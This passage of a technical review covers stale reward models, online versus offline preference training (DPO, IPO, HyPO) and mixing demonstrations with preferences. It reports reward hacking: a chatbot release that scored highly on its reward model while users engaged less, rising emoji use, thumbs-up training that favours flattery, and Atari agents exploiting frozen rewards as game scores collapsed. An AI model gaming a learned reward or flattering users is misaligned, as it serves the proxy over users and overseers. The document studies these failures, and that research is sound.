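The bottom row of the table suggests that the old labels did not become false. The December model, trained on all four batches, ranked 74.2% of the static September pairs correctly, slightly more than the September model did. If people had begun to prefer what they used to reject, one model would have had trouble fitting both sets of labels, unless it could tell the batches apart in some other way. More probably, the later pairs differed in ways that the September data didn't cover. The results also give little sign of misspecification, since a single model could fit both the old and new pairs.

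It's much harder to say how much of the drop came from policy drift, because the users, their prompts and the product also changed between batches. The product gained the ability to generate images over this series of releases. The annotators' questions changed somewhat too, although Nie and colleagues tried to keep the guidelines consistent. Many of the paired answers came from a pool of models, and others came from prompting a model to rewrite an answer, so the pairs weren't simply samples from the latest chatbot. In describing the comparison, the team also doesn't explain how it separated training pairs from test pairs. Any overlap would raise the figures for labels a model had already learned from and make the drop look larger.

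To isolate policy drift, the team would have had to give the old and new chatbots the same prompts and have the same annotators compare their answers. The table shows more broadly that a reward model can be of little use for next month's data, which still matters to a developer.

### When the learned score and the users disagreed

People can use a chatbot less when its policy scores too well on the reward model, as happened with version 12. On conversations from users, the reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for the successful releases. On conversations from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Meta then compared the versions for a week on randomly chosen groups of users. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbot, rose by just 0.05%. Engagement depth, which measures how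 much its users used it, fell by 2.9%. The release before version 12 had raised depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aim for about 60%. Emoji use also rose sharply around this release, which would fit a policy that had found an easy way to score highly. But this is one release, and a threshold based on a handful of releases may not apply to other systems. Stale preference labels may also not have been the only cause. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason they don't use predictions of users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, directly in reinforcement learning.

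In another experiment, Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with its latest chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. Meta assigned users at random, so the choice of prompts is a good explanation for the difference. Each chatbot prompt includes the conversation so far, so the older prompts contained an older policy's replies.

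This is strong evidence that old situations are worse for training, but it doesn't show how much worse old labels are, since the experiment didn't vary the labels. The prompts can also change the policy in ways the reward model doesn't reward. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before scoring them, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of the earlier conversation.

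All these user tests measure engagement, which isn't the same as what is good for the user. Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to predict the thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. People may spend more time with a chatbot because the conversations are better or because the chatbot has become harder to leave.

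### Checking the reward during training

A more direct approach is to check the reward on the policy's own answers during training. With human preferences, people would have to judge new answers throughout the run. For mathematics problems with known solutions, a program can check the answers at almost no cost.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 100 steps. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter judge, which read each answer without seeing the solution and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left the judge unchanged. A program recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers was correct.

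The judge showed no sign of becoming less reliable. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, so the policy didn't raise its reward without improving. On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the correct solutions.

This result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about preference labels. The labelled answers set only two parameters, so little in the judge could go stale. Most of its mathematical ability came from other sources. The judge was also far larger than the policy, and 100 steps is a short run. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and they report one run for each reward.

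The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor changed the problems. On 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, it gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. On the full set of problems, its probabilities had been slightly too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overestimate to the labelled answers, which came from problems of mixed difficulty. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout this run, so the mismatch came from the choice of problems and didn't grow as the policy changed.

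## Does training directly on preference pairs avoid the problem?

A developer who distrusts an old reward model can skip it and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. This is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and there is no separate score for the policy to exploit. But the labels still cover only the answers that people compared, so the policy has to extrapolate to all the others. In controlled comparisons, policies trained this way have usually performed worse than policies trained on their own fresh responses, even when a reward model trained on the old labels scores those responses. Researchers disagree about why.

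### What the losses leave free

The most popular method is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from a fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that does best under a reward r is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward under which a given policy would be the best one:

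r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Leaving out the prompt, the loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the same two logarithms but aims for a fixed margin c between them:

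IPO loss = (log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)] − c)²

If every label favours the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while the IPO loss rises again once the margin passes c.

Both losses depend only on how the policy changes the ratio of w's probability to l's. Suppose the only possible answers are A, B and C, and the starting policy writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. People compare only A and B, and they prefer A in 80% of comparisons. With β = 1, the DPO loss over these labels is lowest when A is four times as likely as B. The table shows two such policies.

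| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss on "A beats B" | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| C unchanged | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| C takes over | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1.17 |

The IPO loss doesn't distinguish these two policies either. If c is log 4, the loss is zero for both, even though one produces the preferred answer 64% of the time and the other nearly always produces an answer that nobody has judged.

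The loss doesn't determine how common C becomes, so that depends on the training process. If the policy had a separate adjustable weight for each answer, gradient descent would double A's weight, halve B's and leave C's unchanged, and C would end up at 17%. In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so an update that makes B less likely can also make C much more likely.

### Why direct training needs more coverage

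A reward model has no labels for C either. If it happened to score C about 3.1 points above A, reinforcement learning with β = 1 would produce exactly the policy in which C takes over. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that this is less likely in practice, because developers usually clip or normalise the reward model's scores. If the scores must lie between −1 and 1 and still fit the 80% preference for A, C can make up at most 42% of the answers. More generally, if every score lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy is at most 2R/β.

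DPO's implied rewards have no such limit. DPO also applies β only to the answers in the labelled pairs, whereas reinforcement learning calculates the KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy.

Song and colleagues turn this into two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires that no possible policy be more than C times as likely as the starting policy to write any given response, where C is the global coefficient. A policy could always write the same response, so the starting policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, C is a million. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy.

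They then compare the best policy with the trained one, counting the KL penalty as part of the value. Let ε be the average squared error of the reward, or of DPO's implied reward, on the starting policy's responses. Up to a constant factor, the value lost is at most

- global coefficient × √ε for DPO
- local coefficient × √ε for reinforcement learning with bounded scores.

DPO needs the stronger condition because a small error on the starting policy's responses doesn't limit how much probability the trained policy can give to responses the starting policy never writes. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the starting policy writes two of three possible answers and never the third. If β = 1 and DPO's implied reward for each of the first two answers is 0.1 too low, the trained policy has about 10% of its probability left over and can put all of it on the third. Its KL divergence from the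 starting policy is then infinite, and so is the loss of value. The failure in the three-answer table is milder because the starting policy sometimes writes C.

In a language model, the rarest responses are so improbable that the global guarantee is useless. The local guarantee can also be weak, because a limit on KL divergence still allows some responses to become more common by a factor that can grow exponentially with the limit.

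To repair DPO, Song and colleagues propose HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). At each step, the policy trains on old pairs with the DPO loss and also generates some new responses, which the algorithm uses to estimate the KL divergence from the starting policy. It adds λ times this estimate to the loss. In the example, this adds 0.15λ for the policy that leaves C unchanged and 1.17λ for the one in which C takes over, which breaks the tie. Nobody has to label the new responses, because the KL divergence depends only on the two models' probabilities. But without those labels, HyPO can only discourage the policy from switching to C, not determine whether C is a good answer.

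On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO also raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model by 2.3 points. It still did worse at summarisation than PPO with a reward model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore miss part of the benefit of reinforcement learning, for example if a reward model generalises better than a policy does.

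Direct training can also extrapolate well. Suppose an assistant writes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 paragraphs with equal probability, and people compare 0 with 1 and 1 with 3. If the implied reward has a squared term, unlimited labels from these comparisons would recover the true reward. After DPO training with β = 0.5, the assistant would write 2 paragraphs 79% of the time, though nobody has judged an answer of that length. All three labelled lengths would become rarer, including the ones people preferred. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can behave this way when the features link the labelled answers to the unlabelled ones in the right way. A fall in the probability of the preferred answers therefore doesn't by itself show that training has gone wrong.

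### The same labels with fresh responses

DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in their results. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss the same and changed the source of the responses. They trained all the policies in their main comparison with IPO, on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human judge and relabelled every pair.

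The offline policy trained on these pairs. The online policy kept generating new pairs of responses, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labelled pairs, chose the winners. The large judge labelled none of the new pairs. The comparison is imperfect because the offline labels came directly from the judge and the online labels came from a model imitating it, but this difference should have favoured the offline policy.

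Both policies followed the overoptimisation curve again, improving at first and then getting worse as they moved away from the starting policy. At equal KL divergence, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for it but used only one setting for the online method.

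They then tested whether the online policy did better because its training data covered more kinds of responses. They saved all the responses the online policy wrote during training, with their labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on this data in its original order repeats the online run. Fully shuffling the data kept the coverage the same, but the new policy generally did little better than one trained on the original offline pairs. Light shuffling did no harm. Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, at least for IPO. The policy also seems to need responses close to what it would write at that point in training.

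Coverage explained more in some cases. On Chat Arena, the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Shuffled data also closely matched online training under a simpler loss that trains the policy to copy the winner of each pair. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data closed more of the gap with online training on two of three datasets, while the gap for the original pairs shrank much more slowly.

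The best offline data came from policies close to the starting policy, even though their answers were worse. Pairs with one answer from the starting policy and one from an early online checkpoint worked considerably better than pairs generated by the finished online policy and labelled by the large judge. An offline policy trained on the finished policy's pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy.

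Tang and colleagues also used each policy as a classifier, by checking which answer in a pair it gave the higher implied reward. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the labelled pairs correctly, and the online policies did no better than chance, yet the online policies wrote better answers. The three-answer example shows how this is possible. Both trained policies in the table rank A above B with the same confidence, but they write completely different answers. The policies in the experiment also gave less and less probability to the winning answers in the dataset, and the drop was largest for the offline policies.

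The smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labelled pairs. Training on fresh responses didn't prevent this. It only made more effective use of the model's judgements than offline training did.

### Is judging easier than writing?

It is odd that fresh responses help at all here, because a reward model trained on the old labels has no information about people's preferences beyond what is in those labels and the model it started from. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the coverage theory, return to this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that training a separate reward model makes no difference under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and both are trained perfectly. For DPO with a starting policy, the proof also requires that the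 policy can represent the best solution.

This equivalence holds however many labels there are and whatever responses they cover. Each policy that fits the labels corresponds to a reward model that fits them equally well, so if the labels don't determine how often a policy should write C, they don't determine what score a reward model should give it either.

Swamy and colleagues still found a gap, though, when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same human labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points higher than offline training. A round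 of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward model can capture most of what people want, and it can be learned from a moderate number of labels. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that reward. Direct training searches all possible policies, including many that aren't the best under any simple reward, so with limited labels it is more likely to pick a bad one. In this view, the fresh responses mainly help to find the policy that scores best under the simple reward.

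When Swamy and colleagues used reward models and policies as classifiers, the reward models ranked new pairs from the same dataset more accurately. Much smaller reward models were nearly as good as larger ones at selecting the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

Further tests of the explanation used tasks in which judging is no easier than writing. When the task was to write a two-word summary, the benefit of online training fell to about 1 percentage point. In another test, the preferred summary was the one that shared more words, in the same order, with a human reference summary (a measure called ROUGE-L). A model needs the reference summary to judge by this standard, and if it had that summary, it could simply write it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

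Both results agree with the prediction, but they could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. And a reward model without access to the reference summaries will score new summaries inaccurately when ROUGE-L is the standard, which would make fresh responses useless under almost any explanation.

Swamy and colleagues also reject weak regularisation as the full explanation, partly because their online and offline versions used the same DPO formula. This argument is less convincing against Song and colleagues, who argued that the formula restrains a policy only on the responses used in training. With fresh responses, the same formula restrains the policy on what it currently generates. A stronger objection is that adding a KL penalty, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap.

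### When either method can win

The equivalence proof assumes that the policy and the reward model are equally capable. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they aren't. The paper first assumes perfect training and unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses, so the only errors come from limits on what each model can represent.

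| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods are optimal | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Policy can't** | Reinforcement learning does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

The paragraph example shows how training with a weak reward model can do worse than DPO. If people compare all lengths from 0 to 4 paragraphs equally often, the best straight-line reward model has a slope of 0, so reinforcement learning gets no signal to change the policy. DPO with a separate probability for each length would learn that 2 paragraphs are best.

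Now suppose that the reward model is correct but the policy has only one setting, which makes answers longer or shorter overall. The policy starts by writing 0, 1, 2 or 3 paragraphs equally often, people compare all these lengths equally often, and β is 0.1. DPO chooses the setting that best fits the comparisons, and the policy then writes 3 paragraphs over 99% of the time. The average true value is 3.00, or 2.86 after the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning chooses the setting with the highest value, so the policy writes 2 paragraphs more often than it does with DPO, and the average rises to 3.15, or 3.10 after the penalty. DPO does worse because it uses the policy's single setting to rank answers correctly, even ones that the policy will hardly ever write.

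If the reward model and the policy are too weak in exactly the same way, DPO and reinforcement learning give the same result. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh responses with true preference labels, can beat both in this setting. They also construct a case where only the policy is too weak, and there DPO still does worse than reinforcement learning on a correct reward, even with fresh true labels.

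Like Swamy and colleagues, they find that reward models have an advantage when labels are limited. Their example is an artificial task with two-word answers, where people's preferences depend on only k of d features. With n labels, a reward model's squared error can shrink like k log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the difference is about 14-fold, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because the probability it assigns to the first word has to reflect both how good that word is and what the model is likely to write next, so the dependence on only k features is lost. The faster rate requires a method that searches for the relevant features, and the guarantee for a practical version of that method is weaker.

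In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, where another GPT-2 model acted as the judge, Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning outperformed online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. As the number of labels fell from 9,000 to 1,000, an ordinary reward model increasingly outperformed the reward implied by DPO. Using a separate reward model can therefore help or hurt, depending on its quality.

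### What fresh labels would add

The online policies of Tang and colleagues and of Swamy and colleagues learned from old labels throughout. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse the case where every new pair also gets a true preference label. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, the judge labels them, and DPO trains the next policy on this batch.

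The first batch covers the target policy's responses poorly, but if it is large enough, training on it moves the policy some way towards the target. The new policy generates more of those responses, so the next batch covers them better and is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round, until random noise in the labels prevents further improvement.

Let K be a coefficient that measures how badly the policies in a region around the target, including the starting policy, may cover it. Let R be the size of this region and ε the error that the developer will accept in the policy's parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the number of labels needed in the worst case is

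- K/ε² for offline training
- the larger of R²/ε² and K × log(R/ε) for on-policy training.

With K = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels offline and 4,900 on-policy. Only the ratio between these figures is meaningful. On-policy training still needs a first batch of about K labels, so it can't help if the starting policy almost never produces anything useful.

The earlier reward model with a squared term needed comparisons between 1 and 2 paragraphs, which were rare in the old data. A policy that moves from 0 or 1 paragraphs towards 2 produces these comparisons by itself. The proof assumes a simple type of policy that can represent the target exactly, so it doesn't cover the cases where Shi and colleagues find that fresh labels don't help.

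### Where the explanations disagree

The four accounts are partly compatible, but they make different predictions about when the gap between online and offline training should disappear.

| Explanation | What should close the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage and restraint (Song and colleagues) | A KL penalty on the policy's own responses | HyPO beats DPO but stays below PPO |
| Judging is easier than writing (Swamy and colleagues) | Tasks in which judging is as hard as writing, or unlimited labels | Little or no gap in two special tasks, but no narrowing as the summarisation dataset grew |
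| Unequal models (Shi and colleagues) | A policy and a reward model that are both flexible enough, with ample labels | Small experiments go either way, as predicted |
| Improving coverage (Kim and colleagues) | Old labels that already cover the target policy well | Proof for fresh true labels and simple policies |

A constant gap on summarisation doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account, since even the full dataset may be far too small for the policy to learn what it needs. Their account also predicts a larger gap on long tasks that require planning. If the main problem is a weak reward model, as it can be in Shi and colleagues' analysis, longer tasks don't favour reinforcement learning, and direct training may do better.

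Tang and colleagues' experiment with pairs from the finished online policy is hard to explain with a purely statistical theory of coverage. Those pairs came from a good policy and were labeled by the judge itself, so they should have been the most informative, yet they hardly helped. Kim and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for each batch, but a real network takes a limited number of small steps, and pairs it would never have generated may not help determine the next step. The finished policy may also have produced too narrow a range of answers to cover the target.

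The accounts differ most on what would happen if people, rather than the old reward model, judged fresh responses. If online training helps mainly by finding the best policy for a simple reward, new human labels should add little as long as the old reward model is accurate. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the policy converges to the preferences of whoever labels the pairs, so it would learn an inaccurate reward model's errors. If the straight-line reward model fitted to short answers judged fresh answers of 3 and 4 paragraphs, DPO would move the policy towards 4. If people labelled the same pairs, DPO would move it back towards 3.

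## Does adding demonstrations to preferences help?

If a policy has drifted to writing 4 paragraphs, new labels would correct it, but an existing 2-paragraph demonstration might too, without new data collection. Several methods therefore train on both demonstrations and preference labels. In most experiments this works better than preference labels alone, especially early in training, when the policy does little worth comparing. Demonstrations also pull a drifting policy back towards what the demonstrator did. However, they don't bring the old preference labels up to date, and they can hold back a policy that has become better than the demonstrator.

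### Demonstrations as a first guess

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method for teaching robots called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The system gives every possible set of weights w a probability, starting with all of them equally likely. Each demonstration then changes the probabilities:

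new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp(β × w · f(demonstration))

Here f lists the demonstration's features, and β is higher for a more reliable demonstrator. Next, the system shows a person two movements and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. The system then uses the answer to update the probabilities and chooses another pair.

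In the paragraph example, the true value 4x − x² equals 4 − (x − 2)², so learning the reward comes down to finding the ideal length. Suppose that all five lengths are equally likely to be the ideal one, and that demonstrators and labellers follow the noisy choice formula with k = 1. After any demonstrations, a person says that 3 paragraphs are better than 0, and that 1 is better than 4. The table shows the probability that the system gives to the right ideal length, 2. (The calculation includes the normalising term Z, which DemPref leaves out.)

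| Demonstrations | Before the comparisons | After the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 91% |
| One, with 2 paragraphs | 56% | 96% |
| One, with 1 paragraph | 20% | 87% |
| Three, each with 1 paragraph | 4% | 48% |

A good demonstration gives the system a better starting estimate, but three mediocre ones push that estimate so strongly toward the wrong length that two correct answers can't fully fix it.

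Palan and colleagues found something similar in three simulated tasks. With one demonstration, 10 comparisons identified the reward as well as 30 comparisons alone did in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task, and 20 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the moon landing. For the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give, three worked worse than one but better than none.

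Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm in two ways, using either five demonstrations or DemPref, which combined one demonstration with 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred DemPref and thought its robot did the task better. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The reward learned from demonstrations alone often put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm made no attempt to reach the goal when the obstacle was closer than in training. But people didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each comparison.

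Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that collecting demonstrations before preferences gives at least as much information about the reward as the reverse order. This is because a system that has already seen the demonstrations can choose better preference questions, while the demonstrations are equally informative whenever they are collected. The argument is convincing for a single question. For a series, it also requires the chosen questions to be the best possible series, but DemPref looks only one question ahead, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this has no performance guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover corrections like those DAgger collects, where the expert responds to what the learner did.

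### Ranking the demonstrations

T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets its preferences from demonstrations. A person ranks several demonstrations from worst to best. The system cuts them into pieces, pairs pieces from different demonstrations, labels the piece from the better demonstration as preferred, and trains a reward model on these pairs. If the better demonstrations show a robot running faster, the reward model may learn to give higher reward to faster running, and reinforcement learning can then produce a policy that runs faster than any demonstrator.

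D-REX, a follow-up from the same year, produces the ranking automatically instead of relying on a person. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the results on the assumption that more noise means worse performance.

Both methods rely on extrapolation, which can go wrong. If a person ranks answers of 2 paragraphs above 1 and 1 above 0, a linear reward model will score 4 paragraphs higher still. Adding a squared term doesn't solve this, because the ranking doesn't show where the value stops rising. D-REX can also fail to extrapolate. Suppose the demonstrator always writes 1 paragraph and the noise picks lengths at random. D-REX then ranks 1 paragraph above every other length, including 2, so the policy never improves on the demonstrator.

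Neither method updates the reward during reinforcement learning, so nobody checks whether the extrapolation holds for the new policy. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) adds that building preferences only from ranked demonstrations discards the information that the demonstrations are also better than most other behaviour.

### Nine Atari games

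In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to imitate an expert player and then improved it with a reward model. People, or more often a program with access to the true score, compared clips of less than two seconds throughout training. The demonstrations stayed in the training data, and an extra loss kept training the policy to rate the expert's actions above the alternatives. Some runs also added automatic labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the initial policy.

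Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preference labels alone produced no progress. Points are rare in these games, so clips from early in training usually all score zero, and comparing them provides little information. In Q*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Overall, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

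The table compares average scores in the six games for which Ibarz and colleagues list both results. Each policy had 6,800 labels from the program, and the policies in the last column also had the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert player | Preferences only | Preferences and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
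| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

In the three games where the policy scored higher than the expert, demonstrations didn't raise its score. They clearly hurt in Enduro. The Breakout scores are noisy, but the automatic labels seem to have hurt there too, because the expert never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall.

To test what happens when the labels stop, Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the learned reward rose steeply.

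Demonstrations had helped greatly in these games, but they didn't make the finished reward model safe to optimise. Continued labelling gave better protection, because once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it also appeared in the clips for comparison, and the labeller could mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards. However, their test both stopped the labels and restarted the agent from scratch, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the original agent had kept training on the frozen reward.

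### One reward for both kinds of data

In the usual language-model pipeline, demonstrations train only the starting policy, and the reward model never sees them. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose training the reward on both. Their method, AIHF, alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. The reward's parameters move in the direction

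c × [∇r(demonstration) − ∇r(policy's answer)] + [1 − P(w beats l)] × [∇r(w) − ∇r(l)]

where ∇r is the gradient of the score, c sets the weight of the demonstrations, and w and l are the winner and loser of an old pair. The first part is the inverse reinforcement learning update, which needs a new sample from the policy. The second part is ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

The earlier straight-line reward, with its slope fitted to comparisons of 0 and 1 paragraphs, shows how the two parts interact. The policy chooses each length with probability proportional to exp(slope × length). The old labels alone give a slope of 3, so the policy writes 4 paragraphs 95% of the time, and the average true value is 0.15. Adding the expert's demonstrations with c = 1 lowers the slope to about 0.2, which gives an average length of 2.4 and an average true value of 1.9. The slope falls because every overlong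 answer the policy writes now pushes it down, countering the upward push from the old labels.

That is a big improvement, but it is no better than choosing lengths at random, and a straight line still can't single out 2 paragraphs. The reward model also gives 4 paragraphs a 55% chance of beating 3, when the true chance is 5%. The demonstrations limited the damage from the old labels but didn't teach the model to rank the new answers.

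Li and colleagues also argue that pooling demonstrations and comparisons reduces random error. Suppose two answers are equally good and 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, but by chance 6 of 10 comparisons favour the first. The usual pipeline starts from the even split, applies the reward learned from the comparisons, and chooses the first answer 60% of the time. Joint training uses all 110 observations together and chooses it 51% of the time. Pooling helps only if demonstrators and labellers want the same thing.

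In the main AIHF experiment, a separate reward model scored answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, AIHF scored 1.17 and the usual pipeline scored 0.71. With 10,000 pairs, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so demonstrations mattered less when there were more preference pairs. The "demonstrations" were preferred answers from a preference dataset, not answers written by experts for the purpose.

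A smaller experiment on film reviews is more relevant to stale data. Li and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 preference pairs, then used each method's reward model to score reviews written by that method's final policy. AIHF's scores had nearly the same distribution as the true scores, while the usual pipeline's scores matched them poorly. This suggests that demonstrations can keep a reward model useful as the policy changes, although a model can match the distribution of true scores and still rank individual reviews incorrectly. The demonstrations were especially valuable because they were better than the answers in the preference pairs.

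Brown and colleagues go further with LEOPARD, which ranks every demonstration above everything the policy has done so far. For one demonstration d, the reward model maximises

exp(r(d)) / [exp(r(d)) + sum of exp(r) over the policy's runs]

After each round of training, the system adds the policy's latest trajectories to the sum and collects new preference labels. It can also learn from failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the policy's behaviour. The next table gives average true reward over 16 runs. The version that mixed both used half as many preferences and half as many demonstrations as the single-source versions.

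| Task | Preferences only | Demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 |

The mixture had a higher average than preferences alone in all four tasks, but a higher average than demonstrations alone in only two. Most of the differences between the mixture and demonstrations alone were small compared with the variation between runs. LEOPARD did much better than learning from demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, which reached at most 1,540 on Half Cheetah. One possible reason is that LEOPARD keeps training on the demonstrations to the end. All the feedback came from programs, and the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

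### Demonstrations in direct training

Direct preference training can also use demonstrations. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning; Chen et al., 2024) applies the DPO loss to pairs in which the demonstration is always preferred to the model's own answer. The model generates new answers for each round, so the comparisons stay current without human labels. As in inverse reinforcement learning, training ends once the model's answers match the demonstrations.

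SPIN doesn't use preference labels. When Li and colleagues added old preference pairs to a loss of this type, the 1-billion-parameter model's score rose only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64 with 5,000 pairs and to 0.67 with 10,000. In a second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over six benchmarks rose from 60.4% to 64.5%. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

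A simpler safeguard, which Liu and colleagues analysed in 2024, adds a supervised loss to the preference loss:

total loss = DPO loss − η log π(demonstration)

where η sets the strength of the safeguard. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the DPO loss was the same whether the policy wrote A 64% of the time or only 8%. If the demonstrations show A, the supervised loss adds 0.45η for the first policy and 2.53η for the second, so training now favours the first. Unlike HyPO, the supervised loss breaks this tie without new samples, but it too would discourage C even if C were the best answer.

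Li and colleagues tested this combination on the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO alone averaged 63.2% on the benchmarks. With the safeguard added, the average was 63.5% at η = 0.01, 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001, so the weakest safeguard did best. Even a small η can matter, because the log probability of a long answer is a sum over hundreds of tokens. But the differences are small, and the experiment doesn't show whether the safeguard prevents overoptimisation in longer training.

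### Which data stay current?

The methods differ in what they reuse and what they replace as the policy changes.

| Method | What stays fixed | What the current policy regenerates | What people must do again |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref | Demonstrations and earlier answers | Nothing (the system builds each comparison from its beliefs about the reward) | Answer each new comparison |
| T-REX | Ranked demonstrations and the reward | Nothing that affects the reward | Nothing |
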